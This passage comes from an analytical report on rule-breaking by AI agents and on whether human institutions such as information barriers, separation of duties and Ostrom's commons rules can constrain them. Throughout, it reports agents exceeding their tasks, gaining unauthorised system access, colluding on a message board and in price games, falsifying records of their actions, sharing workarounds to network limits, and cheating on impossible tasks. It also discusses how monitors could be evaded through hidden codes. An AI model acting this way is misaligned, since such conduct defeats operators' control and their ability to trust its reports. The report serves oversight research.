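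METR believes that most of the 24 public cases happened in real use, so they cover ordinary use better than the incidents in evaluations do. But 21 of the 24 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share may reflect how much it publishes, and a company that published nothing would not appear at all. The companies could also withdraw from the assessment without notice and redact information about themselves. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

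Percentages calculated from the list have the same weakness. In 25 of the 44 cases, or 57%, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. The share among all such incidents could be different, because METR picked its own cases for interest and companies may do the same. None of the 44 agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all of them. But a case can enter the list only if somebody has noticed it, so an agent that successfully erased the evidence would be missing.

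To turn a count into a rate, an investigator needs to know how many runs there were and how many incidents went unreported. If *N* is the number of runs, *p* the share with an incident, and *r* the share of incidents that somebody notices and publishes, then the expected number of published cases is

*K* = *N* × *p* × *r*.

With *K* at 44, very different rates are possible. These values of *N* and *r* are purely illustrative:

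| Runs | Share of incidents published | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 1 run in 230 |
| 1 million | 10% | 1 run in 2,300 |
| 100 million | 1% | 1 run in 23,000 |
| 100 million | 10% | 1 run in 230,000 |

The same formula shows that the count can rise even if individual agents behave no worse than before. OpenAI's total grew in September partly because its staff were searching old logs, which increases *r*. More use of agents increases *N*.

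Public databases also introduce errors. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries, which has at least two entries for the wiki incident. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places it in spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) says it started in May 2023. Both dates are wrong, so a count of entries by year would record one incident as two and put both in the wrong years. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that existing monitoring is not effective for finding cases in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their users don't share, and they propose a method for detecting such cases from openly available material. This could raise the share of incidents that become known, but it would still depend on somebody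 having left a public trace.

A few figures have a known denominator, but they measure different things. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 8% of its runs, while Anthropic reported workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs from Mythos 5.1. These rates can't be compared directly because one run can contain thousands of outputs. If each of AISI's runs had contained 2,000 outputs and each unsanctioned action had taken one of them, the 19 actions would make up 0.008% of all outputs. The two results could therefore reflect similar behaviour, or a large difference between hard tests and everyday work.

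A useful rate of circumvention would also account for how often agents meet a restriction that blocks their goal. Most agents in ordinary use may never meet one, so a low rate across all runs could hide a high rate among blocked agents. An operator would have to sample runs at random, record in which ones the agent met a restriction, and have reviewers check those runs in full, including the agents' written reasoning. The sample would need to be large. If one run in 10,000 involved circumvention, the operator would need about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of including even one case.

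OpenAI has promised a reporting framework, and Anthropic plans to publish regularly on model behaviour, with criteria for what it will report and when. Consistent criteria would make the counts comparable between companies and over time, but companies would still need to give the number of runs with each count.

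## How groups of agents differ from human institutions

The evidence on isolation and permission rules for AI agents comes from incidents that lasted days or weeks and experiments that lasted hours. People have worked under similar rules for decades, so their experience is better evidence of how well such rules work over the long term, as long as agents resemble people in the ways that make the rules effective.

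### Barriers between people

Banks put an information barrier between the staff who lend to a company and the staff who trade its shares, because lenders often learn news before the market does. Lawyers face the same conflict. *The Chinese Wall Policy*, a university lecture by Young, gives the example of a lawyer for American Airlines who might breach its confidence by also advising United Airlines, but could safely advise McDonald's. Separation of duties splits a task so that nobody can complete it alone, as when one clerk requests a payment and another approves it. Armed forces protect secrets with need-to-know compartments, which limit each person, whatever their rank, to the information their job requires.

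Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned the financial barrier into a rule that a computer can apply. They group all files about one company into a dataset, and all datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. An analyst may open a file *o* if, for every file *p* that the analyst has already opened,

*dataset*(*p*) = *dataset*(*o*) or *class*(*p*) ≠ *class*(*o*).

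Their example has one bank and two oil companies. A new analyst who has opened nothing might make these requests in turn:

| Request | Already opened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Company A | Nothing | Allow |
| Bank A | Oil Company A | Allow, because banks and oil companies are in different classes |
| Oil Company B | Oil Company A, Bank A | Refuse, because it competes with Oil Company A |
| Oil Company A again | Oil Company A, Bank A | Allow |

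If the analyst had started with Oil Company B, the computer would have refused access to Oil Company A's data instead. A fixed access list cannot express this rule, because which data the analyst may open depends on what the analyst has already seen. For the same reason, a manager who wants one analyst to cover for a sick colleague needs a record of every dataset the replacement has opened.

The analyst can still leak information through a second analyst who has opened the files of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore let an analyst write to a dataset only if the analyst cannot read identifiable data about any other company. As a result, an analyst with two clients can read both sets of files but write to neither. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this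 is very restrictive and proposed allowing more writing while adding new barriers as information moves.

The rule also determines how many analysts a bank needs. A bank that advises five competing car makers needs at least five analysts. If all five also choose to work on Oil Company A, none of them may work on Oil Company B, and the bank has to hire a sixth. An operator of AI agents could start another copy in seconds, so this kind of barrier costs much less with agents.

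That saving depends on counting agents correctly. Brewer and Nash warn that the rule must apply to the person, not the program, or anyone could read both oil companies' files by opening them in two programs. Likewise, two agents that share a memory or report to the same coordinating agent would have to count as one.

### Do information barriers hold in banks?

EU law lets a bank trade a company's shares while its lending staff have inside information about the company, as long as an effective barrier keeps that information from its traders. Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2026), in *Know Your Customer*, tested how well these barriers work in Germany. They combined the central bank's register of loans with data on about 168 million trades made around the time of 39,994 corporate events, such as profit warnings and takeovers.

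Banks were on the right side both before and after an event 25.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance, so they could generally predict very little about these events. But when a bank had a lending relationship with the company, the figure rose by 6.2 percentage points for unscheduled news that moved the share price by more than 2%. Banks began building their positions up to four weeks before such news. The extra profit was roughly €400,000 per borrower per quarter, and the average lender had 11 such borrowers.

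Haselmann and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the banks simply understood their borrowers' industries better. First, the banks had no significant advantage before a lending relationship began or after it ended, whereas industry expertise would outlast the loan. Second, they did well in the shares of a company they had not lent to when the news involved both that company and one of their borrowers, but showed no such skill when the news did not involve a borrower.

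Haselmann and colleagues could not observe conversations inside the banks, so they do not know how the information crossed the barrier. Staff may have talked, but the researchers also found evidence consistent with a route through risk management, which regulators require banks to centralise. Risk managers see both sides of the barrier and set the traders' limits. If a trader's limit on one company's shares suddenly changes, the trader can infer that something has happened, even if the risk manager reveals nothing.

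A similar route could exist among AI agents. If the example firm added a coordinating agent that could read both payroll and customer data, the tasks it assigned to the customer-facing agent might reflect what it had read about salaries. Salary information could then reach the customer-facing agent despite the barrier between it and the payroll agent.

Other studies are more favourable to the barriers. *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets* (Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu, 2012) found little evidence that clients of investment banks trade on what those banks learn from advising on takeovers and share issues. This is compatible with the German result, which concerned the banks' own trading rather than that of outside clients. *Shadow Trading* (2019) studied trading in companies linked to the firm where the information originated, such as its business partners. It found fewer signs of leaks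 when that firm explicitly restricted such trading, though firms that adopt a restriction may also be more careful in other ways.

Staff still have a reason to serve their employer even when a barrier stops every message. A bank analyst, for example, can know which companies matter to the bank without seeing a leaked memo. Lehar and Randl (2006), in *Chinese Walls in German Banks*, examined earnings forecasts from 1994 to 2001 by bank analysts who were supposed to work independently. The forecasts were consistent with analysts balancing the bank's interests against their own careers.

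None of these studies compares similar banks with and without barriers, so they cannot show how much the barriers reduce leaks.

### Rules that obstruct the work

People also evade rules when no money is at stake, particularly if a rule slows down their work. They may follow their own group's rules more faithfully than their employer's. Roethlisberger and Dickson give an example in *Management and the Worker* (1939), which describes the bank wiring study at Western Electric's Hawthorne factory near Chicago. From November 1931 to May 1932, an observer sat in a room where nine men wired banks of electrical terminals for telephone equipment, three soldered them and two inspected them.

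The company's target was 7,312 connections per wireman per day. The men considered about 6,600, or 90% of the target, a fair day's work. Group pay gave them a reason to produce more, but they feared that higher output would lead the company to cut the pay rate or dismiss slower workers. They mocked anyone who worked too fast, and sometimes hit him on the upper arm. They also disapproved of men who did too little or reported others to a supervisor.

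Meanwhile, the men ignored several of the company's rules. They swapped jobs without permission, and they saved some finished work to report on another day, which made their output look steadier than it was. Their immediate supervisor knew about much of this and let it continue. The study covers one small group during the Depression, so it cannot show how common such behaviour was. But in this room the men constantly enforced their unofficial rule on one another, which they did not do for the official rules.

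In many hospitals, a nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine, and a computer warns if they don't match. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five hospitals by observing nurses, interviewing staff, attending meetings, analysing possible failures and reading the system's logs. They found 15 kinds of workaround with 31 probable causes. Some nurses taped copies of patients' barcodes to a door frame or wore them on a belt ring so they could scan without going near the patient.

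In one month's logs from four of the hospitals, nurses overrode the system for 4.2% of patients charted and 10.3% of medicines charted. The reasons they gave mainly concerned equipment. For medicines, they recorded a scanning failure without saying what had failed in about 77% of overrides, and a missing or unreadable barcode in about 16%. For patients, they cited a missing or unreadable wristband in about 60% of overrides, and flat batteries or other equipment failures in about 22%. Nurses used some other workarounds out of consideration for patients, such as silencing an alarm to let them sleep.

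Some nurses also worked around separation of duties. Hospitals often required a second nurse to check a high-risk medicine, but some nurses overrode the system to skip this step, and some second nurses confirmed the medicine without looking at it. A log would show the same confirmation whether or not the second nurse had checked it. It would also show a normal scan if a nurse used a copied wristband, so the override rates leave out some workarounds.

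Direct observation gives a much higher figure. In van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, observers followed 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the observers were recording. They used at least one workaround in 62.7% of the 5,793 cases in which they gave a medicine. This is not directly comparable with the American log data, since the observers counted any departure from procedure, in different hospitals and about a decade later.

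Workload had the strongest association with workarounds. The odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer. If nurses used workarounds half the time on a quiet ward, for example, they would use them about 85% of the time on a busy one. Experience made no significant difference, so lack of practice is an unlikely explanation. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a 2025 study of electronic medication systems, describes similar habits, such as leaving the computer in the corridor and memorising what to give.

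A nurse whose scanner won't read a waiting patient's wristband is in much the same position as a blocked agent, because a rule keeps each of them from reaching a goal. Evading the rule therefore requires nothing unique to AI, and repairing the scanner may do more good than repeating the rule. The Dutch result is also relevant to the people who approve agents' requests. An operator that adds agents without adding reviewers increases each reviewer's load, as a hospital does when it gives each nurse more patients.

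### Ostrom's conditions for lasting rules

Some communities have kept shared rules in force for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared groups that share pastures, fisheries, forests or irrigation water. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each citizen send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed over the winter. The rule suited the land, and neighbours could easily check whether people followed it.

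Ostrom identified eight conditions that the longest-lasting arrangements tended to meet. She found them by comparing cases, which does not prove that any one condition is necessary.

| Condition | Village example | Can a group of agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | A list of families with grazing rights | Yes within one firm, if each agent has its own credential; rarely on the open internet |
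| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | A limit on cows that reflects the size of the pasture | Yes, if the operator adjusts the rules to the agents' tasks |
| Users can help to change the rules | A vote at a village meeting | Technically yes, but it may defeat the purpose of isolation |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | A herdsman who counts the cows | Only in part, because the monitors answer to the operator |
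| Sanctions that start small and increase | A small fine for a first offence | Yes, but they help only if they change the agents' behaviour |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A hearing before a village elder | Yes, if the operator provides one |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | A state that lets the village run its pasture | No, because the operator can end any arrangement |
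| Several layers of organisation in large systems | A council for the whole valley | Yes within one firm; rarely between firms |

OpenAI did not meet the condition on clear limits when it gave agents the same credentials for its software repository. It also gave many of them tasks that no model had solved, so the rules did not suit the work. Anthropic notes that agents have no court to appeal to, and the three agents it told to rewrite one program in different languages had nobody to settle their dispute. An operator could correct all these faults without changing the model.

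The condition about changing the rules is harder to apply to agents. Törbel's villagers made rules to protect their own pasture, whereas isolation protects the operator or outsiders, sometimes from the agents that have to follow it. If agents could vote on their isolation, those with impossible tasks might well vote to end it. In the performance contest that Anthropic observed, agents reached one agreement that went against their users' interests.

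The agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident met several of Ostrom's conditions. They wrote rules about who could change a file, could object to a change, and watched each other. But these rules helped them cooperate in an attack, much as the rules in the Hawthorne wiring room protected the workers' limit on output. A group that met all eight conditions might therefore be very good at sustaining rules that the operator opposes.

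### Identity, reputation and punishment

An operator can copy an agent, erase its context or give it a new job, whereas a person keeps one body and one set of memories from day to day. This makes many rules harder to enforce. A rule against contacting payroll twice, for example, requires a way to tell whether the same agent made both attempts. The posts on DSE wiki show this difficulty, since one could not infer the number of agents from the number of names.

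AI agents and humans differ less in identity than it seems, because human identity also depends on institutions. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that the Qin dynasty imposed surnames in China partly to collect taxes, and that Athenians had to register with a local community to own land or use the courts. Companies still have to register before they can sue. No comparable system exists for AI agents in general, though a firm can issue credentials to its own agents.

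Without a lasting identity, an agent has little reputation to lose. Hadfield and Koh explain that records can sustain cooperation because future partners can avoid anyone who has behaved badly. But permanent records may let a few agents with long, favourable histories attract all the business. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model in which participants can manipulate their records. Cooperation in the model always breaks down among long-lived participants but sometimes survives among those with medium lifespans, though these results depend on the model's assumptions. The risk of manipulation in practice is better documented, since some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records of their actions.

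A weak identity also makes sanctions less effective. The earlier condition for deterrence, that the expected sanction must at least match the gain from breaking the rule (*pS* ≥ Δ*π*), assumes that the sanction reaches the agent that broke it. If it does so only a fraction *q* of the time, because copies and resets break the link, the condition becomes

*pqS* ≥ Δ*π*.

If only one in four sanctions reaches the right agent, each must cost four times as much to have the same effect.

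Sanctions deter people because people fear losing income or liberty, but a sanction affects an agent's conduct only through its context or training. This makes sanctions harder to rely on for agents, though the evidence is mixed. Monitoring and fines reduced collusion in the simulated two-firm market, but during the Hugging Face incident, agents that expected to fail took risks more readily. Sanctions don't always deter people either. Insider trading is illegal in Germany, but lenders' trading there still reflected private information.

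Legal liability is another gap, and Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to fill it. One is to require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered person or company that answers for all its actions. But the law seldom holds people liable for what they could not foresee or prevent, and users may not be able to foresee what an agent will do with an instruction such as "make $1 million". The other is to treat agents somewhat like corporations, so that people could sue them directly. Each agent would then need its own assets for a court to seize.

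Agents' lack of liability makes rules between organisations harder to sustain. It matters less for isolation inside one firm, where the operator can act against its own agents without going to court. Even for human staff, much of the legal pressure falls on the employer. Brewer and Nash note that information barriers had the authority of law in the UK and gave financial firms a defence against certain criminal charges. That defence gives firms a reason to set up barriers, but courts or regulators have to check that the barriers work.

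### Speed, number and similar judgement

Agents can break a rule and share the method before anyone responds. On DSE wiki, one agent was using another's way around the network restrictions within minutes. Anthropic says current institutions rely on human-speed oversight being enough. The agents' speed therefore makes rules harder to sustain when people enforce them. It is much less of a problem for software checks, which can block an action before it happens.

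Ostrom limited her study to communities of about 50 to 15,000 people, while OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one evaluation. Large numbers give agents more chances to find a way around a rule and leave reviewers more to read. Large numbers also make some rules easier to apply, because an operator can assign a different agent to each of several competing clients, as Brewer and Nash's rule requires, or use a new agent for every approval. In the price game described earlier, collusion is harder to sustain in larger groups. The drawbacks occurred in the incidents, but these advantages are theoretical.

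Copies of one model often make the same choices, which especially weakens separation of duties. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10% of bad payments. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of bad payments get past both. If the second reviewer is an identical copy that sees the same material and makes the same mistakes, 10% get past both, so the second review adds nothing. Hadfield and Koh expect such mistakes to affect whole economies if many firms use copies of the same agent, because the errors will not cancel out. They cite as a precedent the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and was probably made worse by automated trading.

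People aren't fully independent either. Anthropic says its groups of agents, like human groups, failed to use facts that only one member knew. Similarity does help the operator in one way. If copies of an agent reliably follow a rule in tests, other copies are more likely to follow it in the same situation than a new group of employees would be.

### Loyalty and the ability to leave

The Hawthorne men protected each other from management. Agents on the Hugging Face message board also helped each other, and none is known to have warned a person. This makes enforcement harder for any operator that relies on agents to report their peers. But three copies of the same Anthropic model sabotaged each other when they had incompatible tasks. Agents' loyalty to a group may depend more on their tasks and training than on whether they are copies of the same model, though no experiment has compared these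 causes directly.

The threat of exclusion can be a strong sanction in a human group. Hadfield and Koh recount how medieval merchants used guilds and private judges to enforce it before states regulated trade. An agent that the operator removes from a group does not have to find another livelihood, so exclusion protects the group but may not deter agents from misbehaving.

Agents' inability to leave also helps the operator, because an agent cannot join a competitor and bring a client's secrets along. But an agent with an impossible task cannot resign to escape the pressure. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated far less on one set of tasks when it could hand the task to a person. This is the strongest experimental evidence for any of the differences between agents and people considered here. It suggests that operators can make rules easier to keep by giving blocked agents a way out of the task.

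### What operators can do only with agents

Logs can show far more about agents than about employees. Haselmann and colleagues had to infer leaks from share trades because they could not see what bank staff told each other, and Koppel and colleagues needed five methods to reconstruct what nurses did. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident could trace most messages in a random sample to the exact actions that produced them. An operator still has to protect the logs from agents and have someone read them.

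Operators can also reset an agent by erasing its context and stored notes. A bank cannot make an analyst forget Oil Company A's plans, so the barrier around that analyst lasts as long as the plans remain sensitive. A reset agent could safely move to Oil Company B, provided that nothing it learned has entered its training or another agent's files. But resetting agents does not remove the reason they broke a rule, just as erasing the messages in OpenAI's repository did not remove the agents' need for help.

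An operator who has saved an agent's context can replay the moment just before the agent broke a rule and change one thing, such as restoring an instruction that a summary had dropped. A manager cannot do this with an employee. Because a model may respond differently each time, the operator would have to run each version many times and compare how often the agent breaks the rule. The operator also needs to keep the model available, which OpenAI did not do with the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

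Stopping an agent is easy and needs no dismissal procedure, but deciding to stop it may be harder. AISI's staff ended every run soon after an alert, whereas OpenAI let its evaluation continue after the alert in June.

The last advantage is that an operator can test a rule on thousands of copies of an agent before relying on it. Hadfield and Koh say these tests cost less than experiments with people and can use the same stakes as real work. They assumed that, for the foreseeable future, agents would be unable to tell a test from reality. In AISI's case, being unable to tell the difference was dangerous, because the agent may have believed that the real people it tried to deceive were part of a fictional exercise.

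### Can human institutions work for agents?

Hadfield and Koh argue that societies will have to build new institutions for agents and can learn from the ones that made markets work for people. Besides identity and liability, they discuss licences for agents in fields such as law and finance, and approved platforms where agents can trade under supervision. Their strongest precedent is the corporation. Like an agent, it is artificial and cannot be imprisoned, but law and record-keeping have allowed strangers to deal with corporations for centuries.

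*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) argues that people can still design the rules and incentives of agent markets before they take shape. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) treats economic institutions in general as a range of designs for artificial agents. It draws on two decades of research into "electronic institutions", in which software enforces the rules of interaction, and cites work on preserving the limits on an agent's authority when someone copies it or restores an earlier version.

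Some experimental evidence supports this approach. Hadfield and Koh cite a study in which artificial agents that learned by trial and error cooperated better when they could make formal contracts with each other. But they point out that much human cooperation rests on informal agreements, which work because people share norms about what to do in situations a contract doesn't cover. Whether agents can acquire such norms is an open question.

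One argument against comparing groups of agents to corporations is that corporations act through people who can lose their jobs or go to prison. Their success therefore does not show that institutions can control an artificial entity with no such people inside it. Anthropic adds that language models have learned about human history from their training text, but may not have the dispositions that this history produced in people. A human team may also spend weeks in meetings because doing the wrong work is expensive, while explaining a task takes an agent about as much effort as doing it.

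Hadfield and Koh share some of these doubts. They warn against simply relabelling people as agents in economic models, because small differences between the two can grow when many agents interact. Much of their evidence concerns models from 2024 and 2025, and they acknowledge that findings about one generation may not hold for the next.

The analogy with human institutions is more reliable for some rules than for others. Brewer and Nash's rule for opening files depends on an accurate record and a program that can refuse access, which both work whatever the user's motives are. A rule that works because people fear for their careers needs a substitute for that fear before it can work with agents. Rules that depend on authority also need a substitute for it. When Anthropic named one agent chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, this made little difference to how the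 group worked.

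## Competing proposals for rules that last

In the 2026 incidents, agents shared resources that could carry messages, often had no permitted way to get help, and risked little by breaking the rules. Some had also trained on tasks that rewarded teamwork. Four proposals each try to remove one of these causes.

### Isolation from the start

If each agent in the Hugging Face evaluation had used its own read-only copy of the repository, no agent could have reached another through the repository, regardless of what the agents were trying to do or whether anyone responded to an alert.

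Partial separation also helps. If 1,000 agents share one writable folder, 499,500 pairs can communicate through it. Giving each group of ten its own folder reduces that number to 4,500, a 99% drop.

Jing and colleagues call the general approach isolation by construction. The designer gives each interface a contract that limits the trust, authority, capabilities and stored data involved in a transfer. In the firm, hours could pass from scheduling to payroll as data, but a payment order would exceed the contract. Jing and colleagues also want designs to include a way to repair shared memory after an attack. Their survey suggests that partitioned memory and separate privileges may be more durable than filtering prompts, but it doesn't measure how long either approach lasts.

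Strict isolation limits cooperation among agents and can also hide wrongdoing. Anderson describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Claude to split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking jobs and had other Claude agents carry them out. No single job revealed the plan, and Anthropic's monitoring failed. A firm that isolates its agents and checks them one at a time would create similar conditions.

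Defenders of isolation can answer that the operator doesn't have to isolate the monitor too. The monitor can read every agent's log and look for patterns across them, as long as it can't pass anything back to the agents. This access puts many of the firm's secrets in one place, so the monitor needs especially strict protection.

Changes after launch are harder to deal with. Reid and colleagues list agents' ability to open new channels while running as a risk factor, because an agent may then reach services that nobody considered when setting the rules. If an extension lets the payroll agent save files online, the firm may have added a shared resource without changing any permission between agents. To keep the agents isolated, somebody has to check regularly for such additions.

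### Channels that agents have a reason to use

Blocked agents often look for help, so an operator could give them an approved way to ask for it, much as *ImpossibleBench* let agents hand a task to a person. To be useful, this channel would have to let the operator read the requests, which would also reveal faulty tasks. If the request for a protein file in May 2026 had reached OpenAI's staff, they could have supplied the file or ended the task.

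A channel can be useful even if it limits what agents share. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial by Swift, the international payments network, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. For handoffs inside one organisation, Reid and colleagues suggest a readable form that states the objective, sender, recipient, task and context. The operator can then ask reviewers to reconstruct finished jobs and measure how often the reconstructions are correct.

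The same channel may help agents collude, as it did in Anthropic's price game. Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring the channel may push agents towards hidden codes if the overseer's limits conflict with the agents' objectives. A program that paraphrases every message would block many of these codes, but not all.

Reading all 70,000 messages and files on the main Hugging Face board, at ten seconds each, would also take about 194 hours, or a full working week for five people.

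Supporters of monitored channels don't need people to read every message. Reid and colleagues suggest automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for irreversible or unusual ones. They also advise keeping the agents' messages and the monitor's scores out of training, so that training doesn't reward agents for using hidden codes to escape detection. Anderson thinks some pressure to use such codes may arise anyway.

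It is also uncertain whether agents would use a permitted channel instead of a forbidden one or in addition to it. An experimenter could give all blocked agents the same forbidden channel, offer half of them a permitted one as well, and compare how often each half broke the rule.

### An economy with identities and sanctions

Isolation and monitored channels work best when one operator runs the whole environment. *Virtual Agent Economies*, mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes rules for markets in which agents with different owners trade. It calls such a market a sandbox economy, using "sandbox" more loosely than in the earlier sense of a closed computing environment. The market's permeability is how much it and the human economy can affect each other. A completely sealed market would be useless, but limits on permeability could keep a crash among agents from spreading to the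 human economy. One possible limit is to give agents their own currency and supervise its exchange for ordinary money.

The firm's scheduling agent might use such a market to hire temporary staff:

1. Each agent has a lasting identifier linked to cryptographic keys, so it can sign offers and others can check who made them.
2. The market signs a credential stating, for example, that an employment agency's agent has filled 500 shifts. The scheduling agent checks the signature and decides whether to trust the market that issued it.
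3. Automated overseers watch for signs of fraud. A second automated layer can freeze a suspicious trade and collect evidence, and people decide the most difficult cases.
4. A regulator can revoke an agent's credentials or exclude it from the market.

The agents could also protect their owners' secrets. For example, the scheduling agent could use a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has enough money for a booking without revealing its budget.

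Exclusion deters cheating only if it is expensive to return under a new name. Suppose an agent's good standing is worth *R* to its owner, a new identity with equal standing costs *E*, and cheating leads to exclusion with probability *p*. The expected loss is then

*p* × min(*R*, *E*).

If an identity's standing is worth 10,000 and the chance of exclusion is 50%, the expected loss is 5,000 when the owner can't replace the identity, but only 50 when a replacement costs 100. *Virtual Agent Economies* partly addresses this by linking some benefits to proof that a unique person controls an account. But it also suggests unregistered identifiers for disposable agents, and anyone could create those identifiers freely.

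Penalties could instead fall on owners, who can't change identity as easily as agents can. The paper recommends treating a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much as the law treats a corporation. This would give owners a reason to choose and supervise their agents carefully, though it might not restrain an agent during a task.

Stronger agents may also win better deals for their owners. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests giving every user's agent the same budget, though a stronger agent might still bid better. The paper reports no trial of the whole design and recommends supervised pilots with limited tasks, such as managing a university campus's energy grid. One firm can't build such a market alone, because the market's permeability depends on the choices of everyone who takes part.

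### Training agents to respect boundaries

A trained tendency to keep to the rules would go wherever the agent goes, including public websites where the firm has no checks. It might also cover channels that nobody has listed. Training agents to report collusion could be especially effective because one report may be enough. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.5% chance of telling a person, the chance of at least one report would be

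1 − (1 − 0.005)^1,200 ≈ 0.998.

Investigators found no agent on the Hugging Face board that did so. Copies of one model are unlikely to make this decision independently. Anderson suggests that the group may also have contained few agents likely to object, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

Reports can also waste staff time. Suppose 10 of 10,000 exchanges between agents involve collusion. If agents report all 10, along with 1% of the innocent exchanges, staff receive about 110 reports, about 100 of them false.

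The larger difficulty is teaching agents both to cooperate with their peers and to refuse them when necessary. Anderson expects each kind of multi-agent training to have its own side effects:

| What training rewards | What may go wrong |
|---|---|
| Working as a helper under a coordinating agent | Agents abandon their own tasks for a group's; their messages become harder for people to read |
| Contributing more than other agents | Free-riding, false claims of credit, and hiding work so that others can't claim it |
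| Competing with other agents | Conflict, exploitation and attempts to gain power; resistance to manipulation may make agents harder to correct |

The evidence for these effects varies in strength. OpenAI believes that helper training made its agents more likely to defer to other agents, and Claude's conduct in Vending Bench Arena shows what competitive training can do. The effects of rewarding agents for their share of the work are only a prediction.

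Anderson argues that adding another model to penalise collusion would not solve the problem. As long as collusion is associated with high reward, training pushes agents to collude more subtly, and they may cooperate to hide it from the second model.

Developers can instead stop rewarding the behaviour, as Anthropic did after cartels formed in Vending Bench Arena. Anderson also recommends monitors built on a different model, ideally one from another model family.

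Even successful training may wear off. Anthropic ran an experiment in which Claude developed methods for correcting alignment failures. The results were encouraging, but Anthropic did not test whether the gains survived extensive further training on other tasks. A developer that keeps training a model for business or security work would have to retest its restraint afterwards.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

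OpenAI removed the shared repository after the attack on Hugging Face and says its current monitoring would have caught the agents earlier. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A misconfigured outside evaluation environment had given the models internet access.

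According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic announced changes to its containment, monitoring and models, and new rules for outside testers. It moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planned an independent review with METR. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists real-time monitoring, hardened sandboxes and stricter controls on training.

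In a later assessment, Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour. One tests what a blocked agent does, using a security exercise that a configuration error has made impossible to solve within the permitted scope. Anthropic is also fixing or removing training environments that encourage misconduct.

These measures draw on the proposals for stricter isolation and better training, but announcing them doesn't show that they work. OpenAI has published one relevant result, the hundredfold reduction in its preliminary tests, but it concerns the instructions and software in its products, not the repairs made after the attack. Anthropic cautions that the most worrying behaviour is still hard to find before release, and that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. To show that its changes had an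 effect, each company would have to publish violation rates from before and after, using tests that its staff had not relied on when designing the changes.

A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar questions whether Anthropic would have noticed the incidents on its own. Anthropic says the earliest took place in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. It began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter also cites a case in which Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but concluded that it was in a simulation. An agent trained to respect a boundary can still cross it if it wrongly decides that the boundary doesn't apply.

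### Official guidance for the three settings

The Australian AI Safety Institute released the study by Reid and colleagues in August 2026, and Solomon summarised its advice for organisations. Neither publication is binding. Reid and colleagues offer a range of controls and leave each organisation to choose among them based on the likely harm and cost.

| Setting | Advice from Solomon | Options from Reid and colleagues |
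|---|---|---|
| One organisation | Test the agents together as a system | A separate identity and a named owner for each agent; logs of the whole chain of actions; a shutdown command that also stops helpers |
| Several organisations | Agree on safeguards, monitoring and escalation before agents interact | A contract on obligations, liability and disputes; shared message formats and identity systems |
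| Open internet | Expect attack or manipulation, limit access and use agreed standards | Contain and verify every interaction; support voluntary standards and public infrastructure |

Reid and colleagues recommend that each running copy of an agent have its own identity, not just each model or design. They also advise against shared credentials like those OpenAI's agents had.

Reid and colleagues suggest testing a few agents in a sandbox first, then gradually making the system larger and more realistic. Testers should also introduce faults, such as an unavailable helper or a corrupted result. The firm could use this method to see whether its payroll agent stops, asks for help or looks for a way round a rule when the scheduling agent doesn't answer.

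These controls depend more on other parties as agents move beyond one organisation. The firm can issue identities to its own agents, but it needs the employment agency's agreement for a shared system and much wider cooperation for one that works on the open internet. SIPRI makes a similar point about testing. When its essay appeared, no framework required or enabled AI companies to test how their agents behaved together. The essay proposes shared norms of behaviour for agents and neutral sandboxes for such tests, which bodies such as the UN's telecommunications agency could help coordinate. The Cooperative AI Foundation, where Anderson works, funded the essay, so the agreement between Anderson and SIPRI on the risks of interaction is not fully independent.

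### One deployment under each proposal

Suppose the example firm hires temporary staff through an employment agency's agent. On payday, the payroll agent finds that one temporary worker's hours are missing. The agency's agent has a record of those hours and could leave it in a folder that both agents can access.

| Proposal | Permits | Logs | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict isolation | An ordinary program copies approved hours to payroll; a clerk deals with the agency | Each copy and every blocked connection | Shared folders and all messages between agents |
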